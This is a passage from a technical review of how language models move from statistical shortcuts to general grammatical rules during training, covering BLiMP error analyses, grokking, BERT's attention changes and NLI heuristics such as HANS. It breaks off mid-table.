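The hypothesis also covers a case of NPI licensing. "Had Bruce ever" can begin a question, which licenses "ever", but "Bruce had ever" begins a statement, which does not. Both contain the same three words, so word frequency alone can't distinguish them. Bigram frequency can, but it favours the wrong opening, "Bruce had ever", because "ever" often follows an auxiliary verb such as "had" and rarely follows a name.

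Two sets contradict the hypothesis, and both test reflexive pronouns, which normally have to refer to something in their own clause. In "Anna thinks that Peter admires her", "her" can refer to Anna, but "herself" would be ungrammatical. "Her" is far more common than "herself", so frequency favours the right answer, yet the model prefers "herself". The other set has pairs like "Anna thinks that Peter admires himself" and "Anna thinks that Peter admires herself". The model prefers the second, ungrammatical version, apparently matching the reflexive to the subject of the main clause. That subject is the more distant one, so the error is the opposite of what a preference for nearby words would produce.

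### How well do bigrams predict the errors?

Manna and colleagues judged by hand what bigram statistics would predict for each set. Among the sets they considered usable, their judgement matched the model's preference in 12 of the 14 wrong sets and all 30 right ones. That would be a very strong association, but they made these judgements after sorting the sets, so they could see which answer would support the hypothesis.

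They left out nine sets with barely any gap and five whose sentences they considered badly controlled. All five came from the wrong group. One contains the pair "Robert has saluted" and "Robert has gone to", with bigram perplexities of 5,112.0 and 83.8 over the words that differ. They excluded it because its grammatical sentences happen to use rare verbs, while many of its ungrammatical ones contain common prepositions. In the "irritating" set, they argue, the difference in frequency follows from what the two kinds of word mean. This distinction is sensible for deciding which errors are worth fixing, but it is a poor reason to leave a set out when testing whether bigrams predict the model's preferences. Bigrams do predict the preference in this set, so excluding it removed a result that supported the hypothesis.

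Manna and colleagues planned to replace their judgements with a real bigram model trained on the same text. Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, had already trained n-gram models on BabyLM for another purpose, and their bigram model chose the right sentence in 59.6 per cent of BLiMP pairs overall. They also published an n-gram model's scores on a few individual sets, which allow a partial check. (That model may have used sequences longer than two words, and their scoring counted ties as correct.)

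| Grammatical example | n-gram model's accuracy | Bigram prediction, by hand | OPT model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most waiters could break those couches. | 93.4% | Right | Right |
| Robert hates that dancer. | 49.2% | Right | Right |
| Roger has noticed whose rivers? | 82.1% | Right | Right |
| Who would all cars' hurting Irene bore. | 26.3% | Wrong | Wrong |
| All students weren't there noticing some box. | 66.7% | Excluded | Wrong |

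The n-gram model's preference matches the judgement in three of the four sets that have one, and is at chance in the fourth. The last row looks like a counterexample, because the n-gram model usually gets the pairs in that row right and the neural model doesn't. Manna and colleagues had excluded this set because its sentences are so odd.

The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on word pairs. The GPT-2 models that Chang and colleagues tracked were trained on about as many tokens per step as the OPT model, and they most resembled a unigram model around step 1,000, before their bigram stage. Fifteen of the 24 wrong sets have their change point at step 350 or 1,250. If the OPT model learned at a similar pace, single-word frequency may explain many of these errors better than word pairs. The "Patrick" example doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because "about" is more common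 than "irritating" almost everywhere.

The nine sets that the model corrected late offer some support for the idea of n-gram stages. Three of them test whether a word such as "this" or "these" agrees with a noun when an adjective comes between the two. In the four sets where the two words are adjacent, the model was right from early on. But the claim that models get stuck depends on what bigrams predict for the late sets, which Manna and colleagues did not assess. If bigrams were misleading in several of those sets too, the model must have been able to recover.

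### Locked in or under-trained?

The run was too short to show that the model was stuck. Its 30,800 steps cover about a billion tokens. Pythia processes roughly as many in its first 480 steps, although the OPT model made 64 times as many updates over that amount of text. Two of the nine late sets have their change point at step 30,000, just before the last checkpoint, so preferences were still changing when the run ended.

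The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, may also have slowed the model's learning. In the published settings, it rises gradually over the first 32,000 steps, which is longer than the whole period studied. Many of the wrong preferences had appeared by step 1,250, when the learning rate would have been only about 4 per cent of its maximum.

The finished model was less accurate on BLiMP than even the 5-gram model in the original BLiMP study. A shortage of text can't be the only reason, because a Transformer called GPT-BERT scored about 79 per cent after Păpușoi and Nisioi trained it on a tenth of the BabyLM text.

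Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They trained a GPT-2 model of about the same size on 100 million tokens of web text, repeated 20 times. It scored above 50 per cent on 16 of the 24 sets that the OPT model got wrong, including 98.5 per cent on the set that pairs "her" with "herself". This shows that most of the 24 errors are not inevitable for a small model with this much text, but not why the results differed, because the text, the training settings and the scoring all changed.

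The other eight sets are a different matter. The GPT-2 model scored below 50 per cent on only nine BLiMP sets in total, and these eight were among them. Four of the eight also have published scores for larger models:

- **"Only":** "Only the guests that the host knew had ever danced", against "The guests that only the host knew had ever danced".
- **Reflexive:** "It's himself that the pilot admired", against "It's himself that admired the pilot".
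- **"There":** "All students weren't there noticing some box", against "There weren't all students noticing some box".
- **Question:** "Who would all cars' hurting Irene bore", against "Who would all cars' hurting bore Irene".

| Model | Training tokens | "Only" | Reflexive | "There" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 100 million, repeated | 20.9% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 40.4% |
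| GPT-2, 124 million | 10 billion | 57.8% | 36.2% | 23.2% | 44.5% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | Trillions | 44.0% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 45.4% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | Trillions | 63.2% | 53.6% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | Over 15 trillion | 61.3% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | Over 15 trillion | 63.8% | 49.6% | 57.6% | 49.9% |

The error with "only" seems to come from under-training, because the same network stopped making it after training on more text. More text alone did not improve results on the "there" set, but the Llama models no longer prefer the wrong sentences. In the reflexive and question sets, even the model with 70 billion parameters scores about 50 per cent, so it no longer prefers the wrong sentences but has not learned to prefer the right ones.

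Renduchintala and Bhatia also tested whether the small GPT-2 model could learn these constructions if it saw them more often. They replaced a small part of its training text with generated documents that contained the relevant construction. About 30 examples of the reflexive construction, repeated along with the rest of the text, raised accuracy on that set from 37.2 to 72.3 per cent, well above that of the largest Llama model. So a network of this size can learn the right preference, but it had seen too few examples. Accuracy did not improve on one of the nine sets, in which another noun stands between a reflexive and the noun it refers to, and stayed just below 50 per cent.

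A model should be called "stuck" if already having the wrong preference makes the right one harder to learn. This experiment doesn't show whether that happens, because the examples were in the text from the start of training. One could test this by adding the same examples either at the start or after the wrong preference has formed, and comparing how many the model needs in each case.

Any such test would need several runs. In another set, where "only" must be present to license "ever", the GPT-2 model scored 55.1 per cent, while the versions with extra text about unrelated constructions scored from 74 to 97 per cent. If scores on one set can vary this much, Manna and colleagues may have put some sets in the wrong group by chance, because they used a single run.

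### Errors that grow with training

None of the sets in Manna and colleagues' study went from right to wrong, but other researchers have seen accuracy fall during training. Bunzeck and Zarrieß classified the shapes of the learning curves for all 67 sets in ten models, four of which they had trained on BabyLM text. They did this by eye, with the help of fitted curves.

| Shape of the accuracy curve | Their own models | Pythia models |
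|---|---|---|
| Fast early rise, then a plateau | 33% | 46% |
| Slow start, then a rapid rise | 12% | 13% |
| Dip, then recovery | 12% | 4% |
| No real change | 15% | 15% |
| Lasting decline or constant swings | 27% | 22% |

Declines and swings were less common in larger models, making up 15 to 20 per cent of the curves in Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters. Even these models ended up preferring the ungrammatical sentences in a few sets. Manna and colleagues suggest that some of the complicated curves show a model recovering from an early error. That could explain a dip followed by a recovery, but not a curve that ends lower than it began. Bunzeck and Zarrieß also mention the possibility that a model learns a feature that helps with some sets and hurts with others.

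Manna and colleagues may have found no such declines because they followed a short run and compared only its start and end. In Renduchintala and Bhatia's longer run of 10 billion tokens, their GPT-2 model's accuracy on the reflexive set first rose and then gradually fell. Word frequencies could explain the fall. Clauses like "that admired the pilot" are more common in English than clauses like "that the pilot admired", and a model that learns this more precisely will favour the ungrammatical sentence more strongly unless it also learns the rule for reflexives.

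The same thing happens outside grammar. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023), an exploratory study, found eight tasks on which the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got worse during training. On five of them, larger models declined more than smaller ones. These included questions that many people answer with a misconception, and a task that requires ending a famous saying with an unexpected word. In both, the wrong answer is probably more common in the training text, so a model can get worse at the task as it learns to predict that text better. The depth charge illusion, which is stronger in larger Pythia models, may be a grammatical example.

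### When the preference is wrong but the prediction is right

The "Patrick" example has the same problem. "About" is much more common than "irritating" after "is", so a model that predicts text well should give it a much higher probability, and more training should not remove that difference. The model can only make up for it at the end of the sentence, by giving the full stop a higher probability after "irritating to talk to" than after "about to talk to". On the corpus figures, the full stop would have to be more than 216 times as probable in the grammatical sentence for the model to pass. A model that made it 100 times as probable would still fail, even though it had learned a good deal about the construction.

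Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found evidence that models can represent grammatical distinctions that their sentence probabilities don't reflect. For each of 25 models, they averaged the internal vectors produced at the end of grammatical sentences from the linguistics literature, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages. They then compared the two sentences of each BLiMP pair along the resulting direction.

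In small models, the direction was a worse guide than sentence probability, by up to 13.4 percentage points. In some of the larger ones it was better, by up to 6.9 points, and on some individual sets it did better in nearly every model. The direction seems to be distinct from probability, since average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points when Li and Kim calculated it from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. However, it did respond to some differences in plausibility, and as with any probe, the model may not use the information the direction captures.

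Comparing checkpoints is a more direct test and doesn't require access to the internal vectors. If the probability of a full stop after "irritating to talk to" rises steadily during training relative to its probability after "about to talk to", the model is learning the construction, even if it still gives the ungrammatical sentence a higher overall probability.

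## When does a shortcut give way to a general rule?

A model usually replaces a shortcut with a general rule in stages. It may apply the rule to some words before others, and parts of its network may follow the rule before its answers do. In models trained on ordinary text, most of this change happens early in training. In small models trained on artificial sentences, the change can happen long after accuracy on ordinary test sentences has reached 100 per cent, and in some runs it never happens.

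### Grokking

The best-known example of late generalisation is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training set and then, after many more passes through the same data, abruptly learns the underlying rule. Most examples come from small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) attributes most of the delay in one-layer Transformers to memorisation, which leaves little gradient for the part of the network that selects the relevant positions. This effect is similar to gradient starvation.

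Grokking is hard to look for in a language model because the model sees most of its text only once and there is no separate set of test examples. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, instead compared "exposed" and "unexposed" minimal pairs from BLiMP. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them on BLiMP every 100 steps, up to step 2,000. In each sentence of a pair they identified a critical phrase, the shortest run of words that includes both the contrast and the context needed to judge it. For "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", the critical phrases are "Paula references" and "Paula reference". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

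They then measured the lag, the number of steps between the exposed pairs reaching 80 per cent accuracy and the unexposed pairs reaching the same accuracy. The table shows the lags in three runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

| BLiMP set | Example of the contrast | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | this sketch / this sketches | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | (similar) | 0, 0, 0 |
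| Subject and verb, set 1 | Paula references / Paula reference | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | the students perform / the student perform | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went bad / gone bad | 500, 600, 500 |
| "There" as subject | there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 500, 400, 400 |

As a control, Muckatira and colleagues randomly split the pairs in each set into two groups of the original sizes 1,000 times and measured the lag each time. For the five sets with a lag, they could measure the real lag in 14 runs. In 13 of those, it was longer than at least 95 per cent of the random lags.

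The control rules out group size as the explanation, but not word frequency. Phrases made of common words are more likely to occur in a text, so the exposed pairs probably contain more common words than the unexposed ones. A random split, by contrast, spreads common words evenly. Wei and colleagues found that verb frequency affects agreement even in a fully trained BERT model. Matching the two groups for word frequency would show how much of the lag is due to exposure.

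If exposure causes the lag, we would expect to see it in a model that passes through an n-gram stage. The lag would then be the time between when the model learns particular combinations of words and when it learns the pattern they share.

### How close is the analogy?

*Sometimes I am a Tree* distinguishes grokking in the original sense from structural grokking, in which a model first generalises by a shortcut and later by the correct rule. Muckatira and colleagues' result differs from both.

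| | What the model gets right first | What it gets right later | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic grokking | Its training examples | New examples of the same kind | Many |
| Structural grokking | New examples on which the shortcut also works | Examples on which only the rule works | About 24 |
| Muckatira and colleagues | Test pairs with a phrase from the training text | Other test pairs | Less than one |

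In classic grokking, a network is nearly perfect on its training examples while still failing on new ones, then abruptly improves on the new ones. Here, accuracy on the exposed pairs had reached only 80 per cent, and accuracy on the unexposed pairs rose gradually. In one run, accuracy on the unexposed pairs for irregular past forms passed 70 per cent at step 500, 75 at step 600, 80 at step 800 and 85 at step 1,400. Muckatira and colleagues also point out that a model's training data may contain many other sentences that follow the same grammatical rule, even if it doesn't contain the exact phrase.

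The choice of test sets also limits the conclusion. Of BLiMP's 67 sets, the researchers removed 19 that the model learned too early and 27 on which it never reached 80 per cent. They then removed sets with no usable phrase, sets with fewer than 100 exposed pairs, and sets in which the unexposed pairs never reached 80 per cent. Six remained, and they left the one without a lag out of the later analyses. Requiring unexposed pairs to reach 80 per cent removes the cases where a model learned familiar phrases but failed to generalise. In one set on agreement with irregular plurals, accuracy peaked at 88.4 per cent overall but at only 75.4 per cent on the unexposed pairs. The study can therefore show that generalisation often comes late, but not how often it never happens. It also doesn't cover negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "ever", because none of the critical phrases in the one candidate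 NPI set occurred in the text.

The 35-million-parameter model reached 80 per cent on unexposed pairs earlier than the 130-million-parameter model in most sets. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to find general patterns sooner. But they trained the largest model with half the learning rate, which could explain the delay on its own.

Attention from the critical word to the word it depends on increased sharply in a few attention heads of the 60-million-parameter model. In one early-layer head, attention between pairs such as "sketch" to "this" rose by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. For subject-verb agreement, the largest increases were in later layers. However, these comparisons start at step 100, when the model had learned very little, so the changes may reflect early learning in general rather than the lag.

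The same problem affects their measurement of code length, the total surprisal of a grammatical phrase in bits. Code length fell mostly during the lag and little afterwards, which they interpret as the model learning the grammatical pattern. But the table with their accuracy figures shows that the loss on ordinary text also fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600, and then only to 4.00 by step 2,000. A model that was simply getting better at predicting English would produce much the same curve. Tracking the code length of the ungrammatical phrases as well would help to distinguish between these explanations.

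### Two rules that fit the same questions

Ordinary text contains some evidence against most shortcuts. Experimenters can remove that evidence by training a model on artificial sentences that all fit both a shortcut and the correct rule. The standard example is forming a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front.

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main-clause auxiliary |
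|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

Linguists call the first generalisation linear, because it depends only on word order, and the second hierarchical, because it depends on how phrases nest inside each other. The training questions are all like the one in the top row. A model that has learned either generalisation scores 100 per cent on new questions of that kind, but on questions like the one in the bottom row, a model that has learned the shortcut scores 0 per cent and one that has learned the rule scores 100. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same design for agreement, where a model could learn to make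 the verb agree with its subject or with the most recent noun.

Early studies with this design concluded that Transformers always learn the shortcut. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that those studies had stopped training too soon. They trained small Transformers for 300,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each depth. Earlier researchers had stopped when accuracy on ordinary questions stopped improving. In the new experiments, average accuracy on the distinguishing questions was below 40 per cent at that point, but it rose to about 80 per cent with further training. Murty and colleagues called this delayed improvement structural grokking.

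Depth also mattered. Models with an intermediate number of layers learned the rule in most runs, while very shallow and very deep models rarely did. Murty and colleagues measured how closely combining words into a tree of phrases could approximate each model's internal computation, and found that models of the best depth were the most tree-like. But even models that failed the test had developed trees close to the ones linguists would draw, so a model can represent sentence structure without using it to form questions.

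### Where the evidence for the rule comes from

Models sometimes abandon a shortcut even when it fits every training question. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that the training objective partly explains why. They compared five objectives on five tasks, and only ordinary language modelling, in which the model predicts every word of both the statement and the question, led to the general rule on all five tasks. Objectives that counted only errors in the question usually led to lower accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rule from the shortcut.

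*Sometimes I am a Tree* found the other part of the answer in the training data. Besides questions, the data include statements that the model only has to repeat. Some of these have a centre-embedded clause, which sits between the subject and the main verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". To predict "does" rather than "do" when the statement first appears, a language model has to keep track of "unicorn" across the clause. Training on these statements therefore encourages the model to learn which auxiliary belongs to the main clause, even though they don't show how to form a question.

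None of 50 runs learned the rule for questions when the researchers left out all the centre-embedded statements, but most did when every repeated statement was centre-embedded. The researchers found a similar effect for the nearest-noun shortcut. In those experiments, the model had to put sentences into the present tense, and the nearest noun in training always matched the subject in number. When 5 per cent of the training sentences had centre-embedded clauses, most runs scored below chance on sentences like "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles". When 50 per cent did, most runs got them right, although the clauses were also compatible with the shortcut.

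Ahuja and colleagues propose that models favour the rule because it explains the data as a whole more simply. They wrote grammars that generate the sentences either hierarchically or word by word, and gave each a score combining simplicity and fit to the data. For the most part, Transformers learned the rule when the hierarchical grammar scored better. This resembles the compression account of Kasetty and colleagues. But *Sometimes I am a Tree* objects that it doesn't explain why the rule comes after the shortcut, or why runs with identical data disagree.

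### Both rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues showed that a model can contain both generalisations at once. They searched a model's 48 attention heads for subsets that followed one generalisation or the other, without changing the trained parameters. At step 15,000, the full model got 30 per cent right on questions that distinguish the two. One subset got 100 per cent right and another got 0, although both handled ordinary questions.

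The shortcut subset was first detectable at about step 6,000 and the rule subset at about step 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5 per cent. Both stayed detectable for most of the remaining training, as the full model moved towards the rule. The rule therefore seems to form well before it determines the model's answers, and the shortcut seems to remain in the model after the rule takes over.

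Chang and Bergen's bigram subsets in random networks showed that a search can construct a solution that the full network never uses. Here the same searches failed on random networks, which makes this less likely. But they also failed on trained models with only one attention head per layer, even though these models got 70 per cent of the distinguishing questions right on average. Competition between separate groups of heads may therefore be only one way a network moves from shortcut to rule.

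When Ahuja and colleagues supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that only the rule could explain, the model learned the rule within a few thousand steps. A search with 128 different settings found no subset of the model that followed the shortcut. English text is closer to this condition than to the ambiguous one, because some of its sentences contain attractors. This may be why the nearest-noun phase in Pythia lasts only a few hundred steps, although attraction persists in finished models.

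### Runs that do not settle

In the ambiguous condition of *Sometimes I am a Tree*, all the runs were following the shortcut when the training loss levelled off, and they scored 0 on the questions that distinguish it from the general rule. The runs diverged only after that. Some settled on one of the two generalisations, while others kept swinging between them.

The researchers measured these swings by total variation, the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

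$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left| \text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1} \right|$$

A run that alternates between 20 and 80 per cent has a total variation of 0.6. A run that rises once from 0 to 100 per cent over 150 checkpoints has a total variation of less than 0.01, whether it rises in one jump or in many small steps. The measure therefore detects repeated swings but can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

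Nearly all the stable runs ended at either 0 or 100 per cent. Mixtures of centre-embedded and simpler statements produced more unstable runs than data dominated by one kind. Just 1 per cent of simpler statements made the model much less likely to learn the rule. The researchers conclude that structural grokking needs competing evidence in the data, and that without it a model learns one generalisation straight away.

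The variety of sentence structures mattered as well. The following results are for data in which all the repeated statements were centre-embedded.

| Number of different structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the rule works only on structures like those in training |
| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swings, and runs disagree |
| 50 or more | Stable, and the rule works on new structures too |

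In the extreme case, when the training data had only one structure, accuracy was high on test sentences with that structure and fell to chance on very different ones. So a model can apply the right rule to familiar structures without having learned it in general. This is a version of the difference between exposed and unexposed phrases.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar delay on an artificial task in which a model could either count symbols or check that they were properly nested. Models that came to check nesting often did so long after mastering the training task. Only three models followed the nesting rule completely.

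### A sudden change in BERT's attention

The evidence for an abrupt change is strongest in BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) trained it three times on books and Wikipedia and tracked whether its attention heads linked words that belong together grammatically. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" belongs with "nests" and "nests" with "builds". For each type of link, they chose the head that identified it best and measured how often that head picked the right word.

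In all three runs, these links appeared suddenly at about step 20,000, and the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply only after the links had appeared. This order suggests that BERT needed the internal structure before it could make the grammatical distinctions. The changes also showed up in continuous measures, so they weren't an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

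To test whether the links were necessary, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

Here *D(i)* is the set of words that depend grammatically on word *i*, and *γ* is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive *λ* penalises this attention, and a negative *λ* rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

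| Attention to grammatically linked words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Permanent suppression harmed both measures. But the suppressed model had its own early drop in loss, at about step 6,000, and for a while it predicted text better than the normal model. Chen and colleagues infer that suppression let BERT sooner learn another useful strategy, which normally competes with attention to grammatical links. Brief suppression seemed to combine the benefits of both strategies, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When they ended the suppression much later, there was no sudden appearance of the links. The worst results came from ending it while the other strategy was developing.

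This is good evidence that strategies compete, but the competing strategy may be unrelated to any grammatical shortcut. Chen and colleagues suggest that it treats the text more like an unordered collection of words. They regard attention to grammatical links as the simpler strategy, so in this case a model's bias towards simplicity favours grammar. Because grammatically linked words are often neighbours, penalising attention between them may also make it harder for the model to use nearby words of any kind. Penalising attention between neighbours that aren't grammatically linked would show how much of the damage was specific to grammar.

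The links were also not sufficient for better grammar, since rewarding them did not change BLiMP accuracy. They were not completely necessary either, because the model with suppressed links still scored well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Questions with a missing object

Kumon and Yanaka also studied filler-gap dependencies. In "What did she buy?", "what" is the filler and the gap is the missing object after "buy". Topicalisation, as in "The author, the teacher liked", is a much rarer English construction that also has a filler and a gap. If a model has a general rule for fillers and gaps, the same internal mechanism should handle both constructions.

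Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tested this at 19 checkpoints of a small GPT-2 model trained on up to 100 million words of BabyLM text. At each checkpoint, they looked for a single direction in the model's internal vectors that carried the information that a filler was present. They then copied that information from "Who did the teacher like" into "Did the teacher like". If the direction matters, the model should stop expecting an object such as "him" and expect a question mark instead. They measured the change in log-odds:

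$$\text{shift} = \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(\text{him})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{?})} + \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{?})}{p_{\text{after}}(\text{him})}$$

For questions, the largest shift in log-odds rose steadily from about 0.8 after a million tokens to 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. The corresponding change in the odds grew from about twofold to roughly 40,000-fold. There was no sudden jump in any of the four combinations of constructions tested.

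A direction found in questions also worked in topicalised sentences, but less well, with a shift of 6.2 after 100 million tokens. A direction found in topicalised sentences produced a shift of 7.8 in questions. This surprised Desai and Nair, who had expected the common construction to transfer better to the rare one. The difference disappeared at later checkpoints. Transfer also worked better when both fillers referred to people or both to things. The model therefore seems to have learned something that the two constructions share, but with details that depend on the construction and the words.

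The steady rise is partly a product of the measure. Even a perfect intervention can't shift the odds by more than the difference between the model's predictions for the two sentences. This maximum increases as the model becomes more confident, so the shift can grow without any improvement in the mechanism. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on agreement by dividing the shift by its maximum. Desai and Nair also acknowledge that punctuation could have influenced their results, since the model's predictions included full stops and question marks. They didn't test whether the model recognises positions where a gap is impossible.

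### Sudden, gradual or in stages?

Whether the change looks sudden depends partly on whether researchers average across runs. Murty and colleagues' gradual curve is an average of ten runs, while the individual runs in *Sometimes I am a Tree* often changed abruptly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same contrast when they trained small Transformers on addition with hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model could add numbers longer than those in training. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs rose gradually. They varied model size rather than training time, but averaging also smooths training curves when each run changes suddenly at a different step.

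Averaging over sentences can also hide sudden changes, such as the hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues found. A change can also look sudden simply because training is so long. Pythia learns agreement across an intervening noun between steps 512 and 2,000, which is about 1 per cent of its training but more than three billion tokens. BERT's sudden change takes about 1.3 billion tokens.

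Changes inside the network suggest that this period includes several smaller steps. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) identified the internal features that contributed most to Pythia's answers on grammatical tests at several points during training. After a billion tokens, or roughly step 500, these included detectors for particular tokens and irregular forms such as "woman". By four billion tokens, near step 1,900, the model relied more on features that covered groups of words, such as nouns for groups of people. The labels describe only a handful of features at each checkpoint, but the timing fits when Yao and colleagues saw agreement improve.

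Outside grammar, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that combine two facts to answer a question. The internal route that produces the answer forms early for some facts, and later training gradually extends it to others. So when a model seems to suddenly discover a general method, it is partly applying an existing method to more facts.

The evidence suggests that shortcuts give way to general rules through a series of partial changes, some of them abrupt. Models seem to learn particular words and phrases first, then a pattern that covers new ones, with the shortcut still available in parts of the network. The evidence is best for agreement, while for words such as "ever", Paape's checkpoints are too far apart to settle the question.

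The mechanism behind a model's answers can change even after the answers have stabilised. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Yao and colleagues found that two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb early in training, and a different head did so later. The number of neurons at the subject needed for at least half of the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but was back at 41 by step 50,000. Many of the same neurons remained important throughout, but they began to send their information through the new head. Yao and colleagues don't test whether this reorganisation caused the small late increase in attraction errors. They could do so by restoring the earlier heads' activity in the finished model.

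## Do shortcuts also arise in fine-tuning and in factual recall?

Language models also learn shortcuts when they are fine-tuned for a task and when they learn facts. Fine-tuning uses a labelled dataset, often one that people wrote for the purpose, and such datasets contain accidental regularities, called dataset artefacts, that can reveal the answer. Models learn facts from running text, as they do grammar, but the shortcut for facts relies on which names occur together rather than which words are neighbours.

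### Deciding whether one sentence follows from another

In natural language inference, a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. The standard training set, MNLI, has 392,702 crowdsourced examples. In such datasets, the word "not" is common in contradictions, and models can beat chance by a wide margin using only the hypothesis.

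McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models also use three shortcuts based on sentence form. They counted how many MNLI examples support each shortcut and how many contradict it.

| The premise entails any … | Where this fails | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
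| unbroken sequence of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| complete phrase within it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row is a special case of the one above, so the counts overlap. Where they apply, lexical overlap gives the right answer 89 per cent of the time and the other two shortcuts about 95 per cent, which is close to the figure for the nearest noun in agreement. The 261 exceptions to lexical overlap are also weaker evidence against that shortcut than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut that treats a missing negation as a contradiction.

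McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer on only half of the pairs. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, almost always answered "entailment", and mostly scored below 10 per cent on pairs where that was wrong. BERT got 0 per cent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

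The same version of BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, so it can presumably tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT could not learn from MNLI how this information bears on inference. People found HANS hard too, but their errors did not follow the pattern the shortcuts would produce. Crowd workers got 75 per cent of the entailed pairs right and 77 per cent of the others.

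An artefact in a dataset doesn't always become a shortcut in the model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found ten surface patterns in MNLI, each of which correlates with a particular label. They had a language model remove each pattern from some examples without changing the right answer, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this pairing raises the odds of a contradiction tenfold.

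In these experiments, BERT scored about 52 per cent on HANS and RoBERTa about 74 per cent. Always answering "entailment" would score 50 per cent. Both models were fine-tuned on the same data, and Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the difference to RoBERTa's stronger pretraining. If they are right, which artefacts a model learns during fine-tuning depends partly on its pretraining.

### When the heuristics appear in BERT

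In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) fine-tuned a 24-layer BERT on 25 to 16,000 MNLI examples, keeping only entailments and contradictions. They turned each test pair into a question of the form "Does it follow that …?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then applied two probes to the model's internal vectors.

One probe, logistic regression, is trained on the correct labels. The other, Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), uses no labels. It searches for a linear projection of the vectors that gives the "yes" and "no" versions opposite truth values, on the assumption that a model which represents truth will do so consistently. CCS depends more on what the model already represents, because a labelled probe may learn the task itself.

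The table shows both probes' accuracy at layer 23. If the model relies on the heuristics, MNLI scores should rise above HANS scores.

| Fine-tuning examples | Labelled probe, MNLI | Labelled probe, HANS | CCS, MNLI | CCS, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | just above 0.5 | just above 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
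| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
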